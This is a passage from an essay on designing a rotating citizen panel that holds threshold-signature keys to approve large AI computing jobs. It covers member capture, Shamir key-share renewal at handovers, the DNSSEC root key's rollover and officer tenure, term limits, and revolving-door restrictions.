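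A greater danger is that captured members train their successors. When a whole panel leaves on one day, outsiders lose whatever influence they had over it. A staggered panel never replaces everyone at once, and a newcomer whose mentor says "this company always rounds its figures down" can't tell whether the mentor is speaking from experience or doing the company a favour. Suppose each newcomer learns from one randomly chosen member, and a captured mentor has an even chance of winning the newcomer over. With two-year terms and a capture rate of 1% a month, the average number of captured seats would eventually rise from 3.0 to 5.3.

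Newcomers should not depend on a single mentor. The panel could give each of them two, chosen by lot, and have an outsider teach the introductory course. Past requests that turned out to be misleading make good teaching material, because newcomers can see what was wrong with them without relying on a veteran's account.

An attacker can also use a regular intake schedule to choose when to strike. Under Japan's 1948 law, new members joined at the end of January, April, July and October, and the commissions held their regular meetings on the 15th of March, June, September and December. Anyone could therefore predict that half the members at each of these meetings would be about six weeks into the job. The danger is smaller on a compute panel with two-year terms and quarterly intakes, because there are always about six beginners. But on each intake day, three of them know almost nothing, and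 three experienced members have just left.

The panel could move each intake by a few weeks at random, but members need some notice to arrange time off work, and the date would leak. A simpler rule would be to decide no new requests for the first two weeks after an intake, then hear the waiting ones in random order. A developer with 20,000 idle chips would complain about the delay, so the panel should publish the dates of these pauses well in advance.

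## Handing over a key share when a member leaves

The two-week pause after each intake also gives the panel time to deal with its keys. A departing member can return an identity card, but a key share is a long number, and anyone who has copied it can keep using the copy. Unless the panel prevents this, rotation slowly creates a second group of keyholders who no longer answer to anybody.

Suppose each departing member simply passes their share to a successor. With one-year terms, six members leave at each intake. After three intakes, the 18 former members could rebuild the key if they had all kept copies of their shares, since rebuilding it takes only 16. With two-year terms this takes six intakes, and with three-year terms it takes eight.

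Short terms also spread each share among more people. Over six years, one-year terms would give each share six holders. If each holder had a 10% chance of keeping a copy and selling it, an outsider would have about a 4% chance of collecting at least 16 different shares. With two-year terms, each share would have three holders and the chance would be about 1 in 17,000. The 10% is invented, but the comparison shows that rotation makes copied keys more dangerous, although it protects the panel from captured members.

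### Dividing a key into shares

Most schemes for dividing a key rely on a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. A small example can use arithmetic modulo 11, which replaces every result with its remainder after division by 11, so 13 becomes 2.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, here 3, to form the line 7 + 3x, which equals the secret at x = 0. Each holder receives the line's value at x = 1, 2 or 3, modulo 11. Holder 1 receives 10, holder 2 receives 2 (13 modulo 11), and holder 3 receives 5 (16 modulo 11).

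Two points determine a line, so holders 1 and 2 can recover the secret from their shares. The line goes from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, which is the same as +3 modulo 11. Going back one step from 10 therefore gives the secret, 7. Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 11 possible secrets lies on some line that passes through holder 1's share. The panel of 24 would use far larger numbers and a curve that takes 16 points to determine.

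### Renewing the shares

The holders can change all their shares without changing the secret. They add a second line that passes through zero, such as 4x, which turns 7 + 3x into 7 + 7x. The new shares are 3, 10 and 6. The line still starts at 7, so the chips that check the panel's signatures need no update.

Now suppose holder 1 left before the renewal and kept the old share, 10. Holder 2 offers to combine it with their new share, which also happens to be 10. The line through these two points is flat, so it gives 10 as the secret, which is wrong.

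The old share still works with other old shares, though. If holder 2 has also kept the old 2, the two of them can still recover 7. Renewal protects the key only if enough of the remaining holders delete their old shares to leave fewer than the threshold. On the panel of 24, no more than 15 old shares can remain. The panel should assume that all three leavers kept copies, so at least nine of the 21 remaining members must delete theirs.

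Nobody should choose the added curve alone, because someone who knew it was the line 4x could turn holder 1's old share, 10, into the new share, 3. Every panel member's device should contribute a random part of the curve, so that no one person knows the total.

A half-finished renewal could also leave the panel unable to sign. If 12 members have new shares and the other 12 have only old ones, neither group has the 16 matching shares a signature requires. Members should therefore keep their old shares until they have made a test signature with the new ones, then delete the old ones immediately.

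Renewing the shares doesn't help if somebody already has the whole key. In the simplest schemes, a computer reassembles the key each time the panel signs, so a dishonest technician needs to copy it only once. Newer methods let each member's device produce its part of a signature without reassembling the key, and a compute panel should use one of those.

### Replacing the key itself

A new key makes every old share useless, even if it was never deleted. But everything that checks signatures must then be updated to accept the new key, which can take a long time, as it did for the internet's domain name system.

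The internet's naming system turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that an address is genuine, and these checks ultimately depend on one root key, the key signing key (KSK). Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of ICANN, manages this key.

The first replacement of the root key was due on 11 October 2017. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* (2018) explains that confusing signals from the root servers delayed it by exactly a year. For the second replacement, PTI generated a new key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025, according to *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* from the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), whose naming functions PTI carries out. Publishing the key then gave computers 21 months to start trusting it before they had to depend on it.

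The switch took place on schedule on 11 October 2026. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, says that ICANN declared the switch complete four days later but was still assessing reports that some systems had been affected. According to IANA's timetable, PTI will revoke the old key in January 2027 and remove it from the system in March.

IANA now aims to replace the key every three years, which it considers often enough to keep software and procedures adaptable without too much disruption. The previous key had been signing for eight years, although PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) says to schedule a replacement as required or after five years.

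A compute panel could probably replace its key faster, because its chips would sit in known data centres, while almost anyone can run a computer that checks the internet's signatures. But with a million chips, every replacement would risk leaving some unable to recognise a valid approval. And if chips accept a new key because the old one has signed it, a thief with the old key could introduce a false successor. The panel should therefore replace the key every few years for practice, and at once if somebody may have copied it, but not at every intake.

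### Credentials that only unlock a machine

The panel could instead keep the whole key inside a secure machine and give members credentials that unlock it. When a member leaves, the machine stops accepting that person's credential. This is quick, and it doesn't depend on anyone deleting a key share. However, whoever administers the machine might be able to cancel an honest member's credential or issue extra ones to friends.

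| Method | What the panel has to do | What a former member's copy could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the share on | Hand it to the successor | Help rebuild the key with 15 other seats' shares from any period |
| Renew the shares | Make new shares and delete at least nine old ones | Nothing, unless 16 old shares from the same period survive |
| Replace the key | Update every chip | Nothing, once the chips reject the old key |
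| Cancel a credential | Change the machine's list of members | Nothing, unless someone tampers with the machine |

The root key's keepers use several of these methods. PTI relies on 21 outside volunteers. Seven serve as officers at each of two secure sites, and the other seven hold recovery shares that cover both. Three of a site's seven officers must take part to activate the machine that holds the key.

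The officers' credentials are smartcards kept on site in safe deposit boxes, and each officer takes home only a metal key to one box. All the smartcards have the same PIN, 11223344, which PTI publishes in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), so security comes from controlling the cards and the room. Under PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), when an officer leaves, the old and new officers check the box's contents together, and the successor gets two new keys to a box with a different lock. Any copy the departing officer made of the old key stops working once staff have changed the lock.

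PTI designed its procedures so that, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to misuse the key is below one in a million. The officers provide only part of that protection, since at that rate the chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is about 0.4%. The rest comes from people in other roles who would also have to take part, and PTI or ICANN staff hold several of those roles.

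Staff can also force open an officer's box at a witnessed ceremony if the officer's key is unavailable. This is sensible for an internet service that must keep running, but it would be dangerous on a compute panel, where a member might be withholding a credential in order to refuse. A compute panel should need a judge's permission to bypass a missing member, and should never let anyone else sign for that member.

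The recovery holders pass their shares on unchanged. Any five of the seven could rebuild the key that encrypts the backups. Each holder keeps a share on a smartcard in a sealed bag, usually in a bank's safe deposit box. At a handover, staff check the bag's serial number, and the successor checks that nobody has opened it. This works if the bag reliably shows tampering. Making a new set of recovery shares is harder, because PTI's procedure requires all seven holders to attend. Under the same rule, one member of a panel of 24 could block every handover by being ill or refusing to attend.

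### A five-year commitment that lasted fifteen

Robert Seastrom became an officer in 2010. He said he had understood the role as a five-year commitment, but he served for fifteen. He blamed the extra ten years on the practice of replacing only one person at each ceremony, the pandemic, and a change of hardware.

These reasons explain only part of the delay. Each site normally holds two ceremonies a year, so replacing one officer per ceremony would still have changed all seven of its officers in three and a half years. Replacing one at a time wasn't a fixed rule either, since IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows two people being replaced at each of four ceremonies between 2022 and 2025. The pandemic did slow the ceremonies, and only one took place between late April 2020 and mid-October 2021. But rotation had almost stopped well before that, and only one of the 21 roles changed hands between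 March 2016 and April 2022.

Fourteen roles then changed hands between May 2022 and November 2025. At that pace, the whole group would turn over in a little more than five years, about as Seastrom had expected. A five-year term was evidently practical once someone organised the replacements.

The rules never required ICANN's trusted community representatives to step down after a fixed period. ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014) says the original proposal was "silent on the length of service", and it asked the public whether to introduce term limits or another form of rotation. PTI's 2025 practice statement says officers and recovery holders will serve "limited terms", but doesn't specify how long.

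Sixteen of the original 21 holders stayed for more than ten years. Four of them still held their roles as of mid-November 2026, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. Subramanian Moonesamy is an officer, and Ondřej Surý, Jiankang Yao and Bevil Wooding hold recovery shares.

A shortage of successors can no longer explain this. NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025) reports that ICANN announced eight new representatives in November 2025. One of them, Lodrina Cherne, took over Seastrom's role, and the other seven became reserves. IANA now lists twelve reserves, but its agendas for the four ceremonies of 2026 include no replacements.

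Nothing suggests that these long terms did any harm. But the holders are technical experts who follow a written script in front of cameras, so an outsider would gain little by befriending one of them. The script doesn't cover everything, though. An officer quoted in LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* (2025) said the April 2025 ceremony was the first without an exception to the script since they took the role two years earlier.

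The same overrun would be much more serious on a compute panel. At a hypothetical capture rate of 1% a month, a member who left on time after two years would have a 21% chance of having been captured, compared with 84% for one who stayed fifteen years.

### A handover procedure

A compute panel should probably combine renewal with secure hardware. Each member would have a small device that creates, uses and erases a key share but can't reveal it. A member who returns the device on leaving should then have no copy of the share. If a flaw in the device lets somebody extract the share, the next renewal makes the stolen share useless by itself. Members also wouldn't have to delete anything by hand.

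With two-year terms and quarterly intakes, the handover could go as follows.

1. A month before the intake, an outside auditor meets the three successors, checks their identities and gives them blank devices. Every current member shows the auditor their own device. PTI asks recovery holders for similar proof once a year, but a panel that changes every quarter should ask every quarter.
2. On intake day, the three leavers hand in their devices in front of their successors and two witnesses. The witnesses check the serial numbers against the previous quarter's log, much as Athenian treasurers counted the temple's gold at each handover.
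3. At least 16 of the 21 remaining members use their devices to create 24 new shares of the same key. They don't need the leavers' help, so a member who has died or refuses to cooperate can't stop the handover.
4. The new panel signs a harmless test message twice, using different groups of 16 so that all 24 devices take part.
5. The remaining members' devices erase their old shares while the witnesses watch. All 21 should do this. If fewer than nine succeed, the panel must replace the key itself.
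6. The witnesses try to make a signature with one returned device and 15 renewed ones. The attempt should fail. They then destroy the three returned devices.
7. The auditor publishes the number of successful erasures and the serial numbers of the destroyed devices, but not the members' names.

All this should fit easily into one day, and the two-week pause leaves time to repeat it if too few members turn up. The panel could hold back a leaver's last month of pay until the device arrives. PTI can't apply similar pressure, because its volunteers have no contract that binds them to their duties, and in 2014 they were paying their own expenses.

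If a member loses a device or the panel dismisses someone, the panel should renew the key shares without waiting for the next intake. PTI stays ready to publish an interim root key within 48 hours of discovering a compromise. Renewing shares might take a few days longer because members may live hundreds of miles apart. The panel should practise the renewal at one of its quarterly drills.

### When a term ends without a successor

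Old shares keep working until someone renews them, so a member whose term has expired stays in power if no one acts. The root key has the same weakness, because everything works as before if PTI doesn't replace an officer. PTI can't put off ceremonies indefinitely, though, because the signatures it has prepared eventually run out.

The member's device should therefore automatically stop signing on a fixed date. But with a strict cut-off, whoever runs the lottery could leave the panel unable to act by not holding a draw. The table shows how many members would remain if departing members' shares expired on time and nobody took their place. The number in brackets is how many refusals would then be enough to block a request.

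| Term | After one missed intake | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18 (3) | 12 (approval impossible) | 6 (approval impossible) |
| 2 years | 21 (6) | 18 (3) | 15 (approval impossible) |
| 3 years | 22 (7) | 20 (5) | 18 (3) |

Letting members stay until a successor arrives would avoid this, but it would reward delay in a different way. An official who liked how the current members voted could keep them by postponing the lottery, which would also benefit a company that had captured some of them.

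A single three-month extension is a fair compromise. Shadow members and reserves should fill the empty seats first. If there are none, all the members due to leave at that intake stay for one more quarter, so no official can choose whom to keep. After that quarter, their devices permanently stop signing. With two-year terms, the extension would delay paralysis from six months after the first missed intake to nine. At a capture rate of 1% a month, one missed intake with the extension would raise the average number of captured seats from 3.0 to about 3.6, which is tolerable for a quarter.

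The threshold should stay at 16 however many seats are empty. If it fell to two thirds of the remaining members, 15 members would need only ten votes, and an official could make a dangerous job easier to approve by leaving seats unfilled. A court should also take over the lottery as soon as the usual office misses an intake. The court would then have nine months to fill the seats before approvals became impossible.

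Jobs the panel has already approved should continue until their approvals expire, unless members vote to stop them. If data centres also need regular licences from the panel to keep running, the law should let an independent regulator renew existing licences for a limited time, but not enlarge a job or approve a new one.

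## Limits on reappointment and on later jobs

A keyholder who can no longer sign still knows applicants' secrets and may still have friends on the panel. A company might want to hire that person, and a minister might want to reappoint them. The panel can forbid a second term, require a gap before anyone serves again, or ban former members from certain jobs for a set time. Each rule prevents a different kind of influence, and a panel can adopt one without the others.

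### Who grants a second term

A member who hopes to stay on has a reason to please whoever decides on reappointment. If a minister renews appointments, a member near the end of a term may hesitate to refuse a project the minister has publicly welcomed, even if the minister makes no threat. With two-year terms, 12 of the 24 members are always within a year of that decision, and if those 12 complied, they would need only four others to approve a request. Letting colleagues choose who stays would be little better, because it would reward members for being agreeable.

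Members could also decide for themselves whether to stay, as in Gastil and Wright's design, which offers two optional extra years. Nobody could then use reappointment to pressure them, but captured members would be the most eager to stay, because the outsiders who captured them would want them to. At a capture rate of 1% a month, about 21% of members are captured by the end of a two-year term. If all of them stay but only 30% of the honest members do, nearly half of the people starting a second term are captured.

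Forbidding a second term avoids these problems, but the panel loses its members when they are most experienced, cannot keep the best ones, and gives them all less reason to work hard. In the eighteenth century, Hamilton predicted that effort would fall, and US state legislatures now provide good evidence about this.

### What legislators do in their last term

Fouirnaies and Hall (2018), in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, collected about 780,000 bills and 16 million individual votes from state legislatures with term limits of three terms or more. They compared each legislator's last permitted term with the same person's earlier terms. Voters tend to re-elect productive legislators, so those who reach the limit are unusually productive to begin with, and comparing them with other legislators would have hidden much of the limit's effect.

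In their last term, legislators sponsored about 1.5 fewer bills (the average was 26 per term), and their participation in floor votes was 2.6 percentage points lower (the average was 90.5%). They also sat on fewer committees and were less likely to chair one, although party leaders may have given those posts to people who were staying.

The number of bills fell by roughly 10% where the limit was a lifetime ban, but by only about 3% where legislators could return after sitting out a term. The drop was also larger in states that paid legislators well. Both patterns suggest that legislators worked less because they could no longer keep a job they wanted.

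Fouirnaies and Hall found no change in how liberally or conservatively legislators voted. This is mildly reassuring for a panel, since it suggests that people who can't return do less work but don't start taking different positions. But a measure of ideology would probably miss a favour to one company.

The result applies only weakly to people who never sought office. A citizen chosen by lottery has not built a career around staying in office. In a country of 50 million adults that draws 12 members a year, a former member has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being drawn again in the next 40 years. Forbidding a second term therefore takes almost nothing away from members, provided the lottery is the only way to become one.

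If the whole effect on floor votes carried over to the panel, average attendance would fall only from 21.7 members to 21.1. A bigger worry is that some citizens will never be very motivated, whatever the rule on second terms. Holding back part of their pay and showing them their results on planted requests would address that more directly than the hope of another term.

The panel also loses the chance to keep its best members, but members who don't do the work can still be removed. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* let one of its councils remove a member who misses three meetings in a row without good cause, if 66% of the council agrees. A compute panel should leave the decision to a court, because captured members could otherwise vote out an honest colleague.

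### A gap before serving again

ICANN's Nominating Committee, which picks people for eight seats on ICANN's board, limits reappointment without banning it. Its 18 voting delegates serve two-year terms and may return for one more after at least two years away. Both limits apply even if a different group appoints the delegate the next time.

ICANN's *August 2023 NomCom Bylaws Updates* (2023) give both the old and new rules for delegates. Under the old rule, delegates served for one year and could serve a second year immediately. The new rule also allows two years of continuous service, but without a reappointment decision after the first. Delegates no longer have to spend that year hoping the appointing group will renew them, so they gain independence without any loss of experience, whether or not ICANN intended this.

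For a compute panel, the gap between a member's terms should be long enough for their colleagues to leave. With two-year terms and quarterly intakes, a departing member's newest colleagues have 21 months left to serve, so after a two-year gap a returning member would find nobody they had served with. With three-year terms, the gap would have to be nearly three years.

A panel that fills its seats by lottery hardly ever needs a limit on reappointment. The limit would matter if the panel kept a list of former members to call on when many seats fell empty at once. Such a list would answer Hamilton's worry about losing experienced people in an emergency, but whoever chose from it would have the same power as someone who grants second terms. A panel that keeps such a list should draw names from it by lot.

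The gap should also cover paid work for the panel itself. While they serve, members of ICANN's Nominating Committee can't be chosen for posts the committee fills, but they become eligible as soon as they leave. ICANN staggered the terms, so half of the delegates normally stay on each year and could nominate someone who served with them a few months earlier. On the panel, a keyholder who hoped to become the next technical adviser might avoid annoying the colleagues and staff who would make the appointment.

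### A job offer that nobody has to make

Suppose a former school secretary serves as a keyholder and approves nearly everything one developer asks for. A few months after she leaves, the developer hires her as its community adviser at $250,000 a year. The company has not promised anything to anyone, but all 24 current members read the news and can guess that approving its requests may lead to a similar job.

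De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why a firm may prefer to reward an official with a later job rather than a bribe. In their model, one firm faces a long series of experts, each of whom serves briefly and may find evidence that a product is dangerous. An expert can hide the evidence and hope for a reward later, and judges whether the firm will give one by how it treated previous experts. Bribes have to stay secret, so the next expert can't learn from them, but a firm can hire a former expert openly. The firm and the expert also never need to discuss a deal, so there may be nothing for anyone to report.

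The reward is credible only if the firm expects to deal with the regulator often. A developer that applies every few months has a reputation to build, unlike a university laboratory that applies once.

A firm accused of rewarding an expert with a job can reply that it wanted the person's skills. That excuse is weaker for someone chosen by lottery, which is an advantage of citizen keyholders. But most of them would otherwise have no chance of earning the salary such a firm pays, so the prospect of a job there could tempt them more than it would tempt a well-paid engineer.

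Patent examiners provide the best evidence that people respond to the prospect of a later job. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched more than a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist group, so the examiners were probably not just choosing the best applications.

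The same examiners were also more generous to other firms in their future employer's postal area, which suggests they were trying to please several possible employers. The effect was weaker in years when firms were hiring less. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21–27% fewer citations, a sign that the inventions were less important. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires an explicit agreement.

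Wanting a later job can also make officials stricter. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) cites research in which lenient bank regulators struggled to find private jobs, while aggressive trial lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission were more likely to get one. But a trial lawyer can show valuable skills by being tough, much more than a keyholder can by voting to refuse a request, so the patent examiners are probably a better guide to how keyholders would behave.

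### What restrictions on later jobs have achieved

Restrictions on later jobs have had mixed results. In records from five periods between about 1949 and 2009, former US state legislators who became lobbyists averaged about 2.6 more clients than other lobbyists. They had about 0.1 fewer clients for every extra percentage point of turnover in the legislature, presumably because more of their friends had left. Other lobbyists' client numbers did not vary with turnover. Making former legislators wait longer before lobbying had no clear effect on their advantage in clients. Each extra year of waiting was associated with about three fewer of them registering to lobby in a state, but some may have lobbied without registering.

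Rotation therefore achieves part of what a job ban would, because it makes former members less useful as lobbyists. But it doesn't weaken their ties to the panel's permanent staff or stop a company from using a job as a reward.

*“Closing” the Revolving Door* (Miller, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, summarises a 2012 study by Law and Long of revolving-door restrictions on state utility regulators. The study found modest evidence that the restrictions made regulators less favourable to large industrial interests, but also that regulators had less experience and left sooner. Miller's own analysis found no convincing evidence that restrictions on state legislators changed how states regulate insurance. Premiums fell by about $117 on average after states adopted the restrictions, but they had apparently begun to fall the year before.

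Miller also found that the parties in state legislatures moved further apart after the restrictions, perhaps because moderates had less reason to run for office. A lottery largely avoids this problem because nobody runs. Some people would still turn down a seat if it meant giving up their career, so the panel might have hardly anyone who understands software.

Some people give up pay to protect their later job prospects. US federal employees whose salary passes a certain level can't contact their former agency on official matters for a year after leaving. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found employees clustered just below that level in 13 agencies, where about 32% of those with salaries near the threshold gave up roughly $7,000 a year to stay under it. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found similar behaviour among congressional staff after a 2007 law. A compute panel should therefore avoid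 thresholds and apply its restriction to everyone who has held a key share, however briefly.

In a simulation by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, doubling the federal restriction to two years reduced regulators' leniency by only 2.7%. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* reports that tightening the restriction would also reduce the supply of people to the public sector by only about 0.14%. But the federal rule mostly limits contact with the former agency and leaves people free to take a company's money, so a ban on taking that money should have a larger effect.

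### The rule for bank examiners

US bank examiners face a ban of that stricter kind. In 1934, Senator James Couzens proposed making them wait two years before working for a bank, but he dropped the proposal after officials objected. One examiner testified that a colleague "has nothing to look forward to unless he can go into a bank". Unlike examiners, most keyholders would have had another occupation all along.

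Congress passed a narrower rule in 2004. It covers anyone who was a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last twelve months at their agency, according to the OCC (2005), a US bank regulator. For one year after leaving, that person can't knowingly take pay from the bank as an employee, officer, director or consultant. The penalty is removal and an industry ban of up to five years, or a fine of up to $250,000 (OCC, 2005). eCFR's *One-year post-employment restriction* shows that the rule still applied to examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in June 2026.

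Regulators have had some trouble deciding whom limits on later jobs should cover. The Federal Reserve (2016) extended its policy to more examiners, after applying it mainly to the chief contacts for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Its inspector general, the Federal Reserve OIG, later found that four regional Reserve Banks used different methods to decide who counted as a senior examiner, though the examiners it interviewed seemed to understand the rule.

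The rule is a useful model for drafting a ban, but there seems to be no published study of whether it has made examiners stricter, so it is not evidence that a ban works.

### A ban for keyholders

De Chiara and Schwarz prefer a conditional ban on later industry jobs to a general one. An expert could work for a firm only if they had reported evidence against it. This removes the reward for leniency and still lets some skilled people move into industry.

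A conditional ban would work badly for keyholders. It would give members who wanted a job a reason to refuse harmless requests, and they would need no evidence to do so, whereas the experts in the model can't invent evidence. Honest members would also approve something from nearly every large developer during a two-year term, so the ban would cover almost everybody.

A better rule would ban former members, however they voted, from taking money for two years from any company that applied to the panel during their term. The ban should also cover the applicants' main competitors, because a competitor could reward members for refusing an application. A university laboratory that applied only once could be exempt, since it has little chance to build a reputation for rewarding members.

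CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that restrictions should depend on the agency people leave and the role they take up. A panel could allow for this by letting a judge grant and publish exceptions. For example, an electrician who served as a keyholder should be able to wire a data centre at the normal rate, but not become its owner's head of government relations. Federal law already bars former employees from ever contacting their old agency about matters they handled personally. Likewise, a former keyholder should never represent an applicant over a request they voted on.

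A two-year ban would reduce the temptation but not remove it. Suppose a job would pay a member an extra $600,000 over three years. If the member values it 30% less for each year of delay, because the company might change its mind, the ban reduces its value to about $294,000, which is still a lot of money to most people. Keeping individual votes secret for as long as the ban lasts would also reduce the temptation.

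The ban would also have delayed some moves that may be proper. For example, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar could not have moved from Anthropic's trust to the company until August 2028.

### How many former members there would be

Short terms leave the panel with many more former members to track. The table assumes that every member completes a full term and then receives $10,000 a year during the two-year ban.

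| Term | People needed over ten years | Former members under the ban at any time | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 480 | 96 | $960,000 |
| 1 year | 240 | 48 | $480,000 |
| 2 years | 120 | 24 | $240,000 |
| 3 years | 80 | 16 | $160,000 |

Even the highest of these sums is small beside the value of the computing jobs the panel decides on. Checking up on former members is harder, because a company can pay them through a consulting firm, a speaking agency or a cousin's business, and an investigator has to look for all of these. If 5% of former members secretly took such payments, about five people would be doing so at any time with six-month terms, and about one with two-year terms.

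Most former members would need little compensation. The work is part-time, so a nurse or bus driver would have kept their usual job and would lose nothing by staying away from AI companies. A modest payment would mainly give them a reason to declare their income every year, and they would have to repay it if they broke the ban.

A software engineer might lose much more, and the panel should top up that person's income to roughly what they earned before joining. It should not match outside offers, because a company could run up the panel's costs by making generous offers to people who aren't allowed to accept them, and a former member could ask a friend to make a fake one.

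### Shares and relatives

A member who owns shares in an applicant can profit from an approval without being offered a job or a bribe. If the member holds $50,000 of shares and a large approval raises the price by 10%, their vote could help earn them $5,000. Members also learn about big projects before investors do, so they could make far more by trading on the news, including by betting against a company they expect the panel to refuse.

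Members should therefore sell any shares in AI developers and chip companies before they receive a key share, and their households should not trade such shares until six months after the term ends. Ordinary pension funds can be exempt, because someone with $100,000 in a fund that puts 5% of its money into the applicant would gain only $500 from the same 10% rise.

Relatives are harder to deal with because they haven't agreed to any restrictions. A company could influence a member just as well by hiring the member's daughter as by hiring the member, but the panel can't reasonably forbid members' adult children to work for AI companies. It can require members to declare these jobs and to step aside when the relative's employer applies. Under ICANN's *Participation Agreement*, delegates to the Nominating Committee must promptly disclose any financial connection to a candidate or a candidate's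 employer, and take no part in discussing that candidate.

A member who steps aside makes a request easier to block, just as an empty seat does. If members also had to step aside when a request came from a competitor of a relative's employer, a company could block a rival's project by hiring relatives of nine members. When a member steps aside, a reserve should take their place for that request only.

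### Secrets and review on leaving

Former members will remember things that a rival company would pay to know, such as the size of a planned training run or a weakness in a data centre's security. Delegates to ICANN's Nominating Committee must destroy confidential papers when they leave, although their agreement makes some allowance for email backups. A compute panel could prevent most leftover copies by letting members read applications only on its own machines, but members would still remember what they had read.

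The duty of secrecy should last as long as the information is sensitive. Details of a training run might be harmless after five years, because AI changes quickly, but the layout of a secure site could stay sensitive for decades. Members must be free to tell a court, the auditor or a legislative committee about wrongdoing. Without that exception, a company could use the secrecy rule to silence the people most likely to know that it had misled the panel.

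Every member should also go through a review on leaving, as every Athenian official did. Bank regulators use a narrower review. According to RegAlert's summary of the Federal Reserve's *Revised Special Post-Employment Restriction for Senior Examiners* (2021), somebody independent must review an examiner's work papers if, within twelve months of leaving, the examiner joins a bank they supervised. A panel should give everybody a short review and give a thorough one to anyone who later takes a job in the industry. Two-year terms would require 12 short reviews a year, compared with 48 for six-month terms.

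The reviewer would look at the member's votes, declarations of interest and results on planted requests. Votes alone could mislead. Suppose a company made 12 requests during a member's term and each honest member had a 75% chance of approving each. An honest member would have about a 3% chance of approving all 12. If members decided independently, the chance that at least one of 24 honest members did so would be slightly more than 50%. A perfect record of approvals would therefore justify reading that member's notes, but not accusing anyone.

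If the review finds evidence of capture, the panel's current members should vote again on any approval still in use that passed with exactly 16 signatures including that member's, because the request would have failed without that signature. The job should pause until they have voted, if stopping it is safe.
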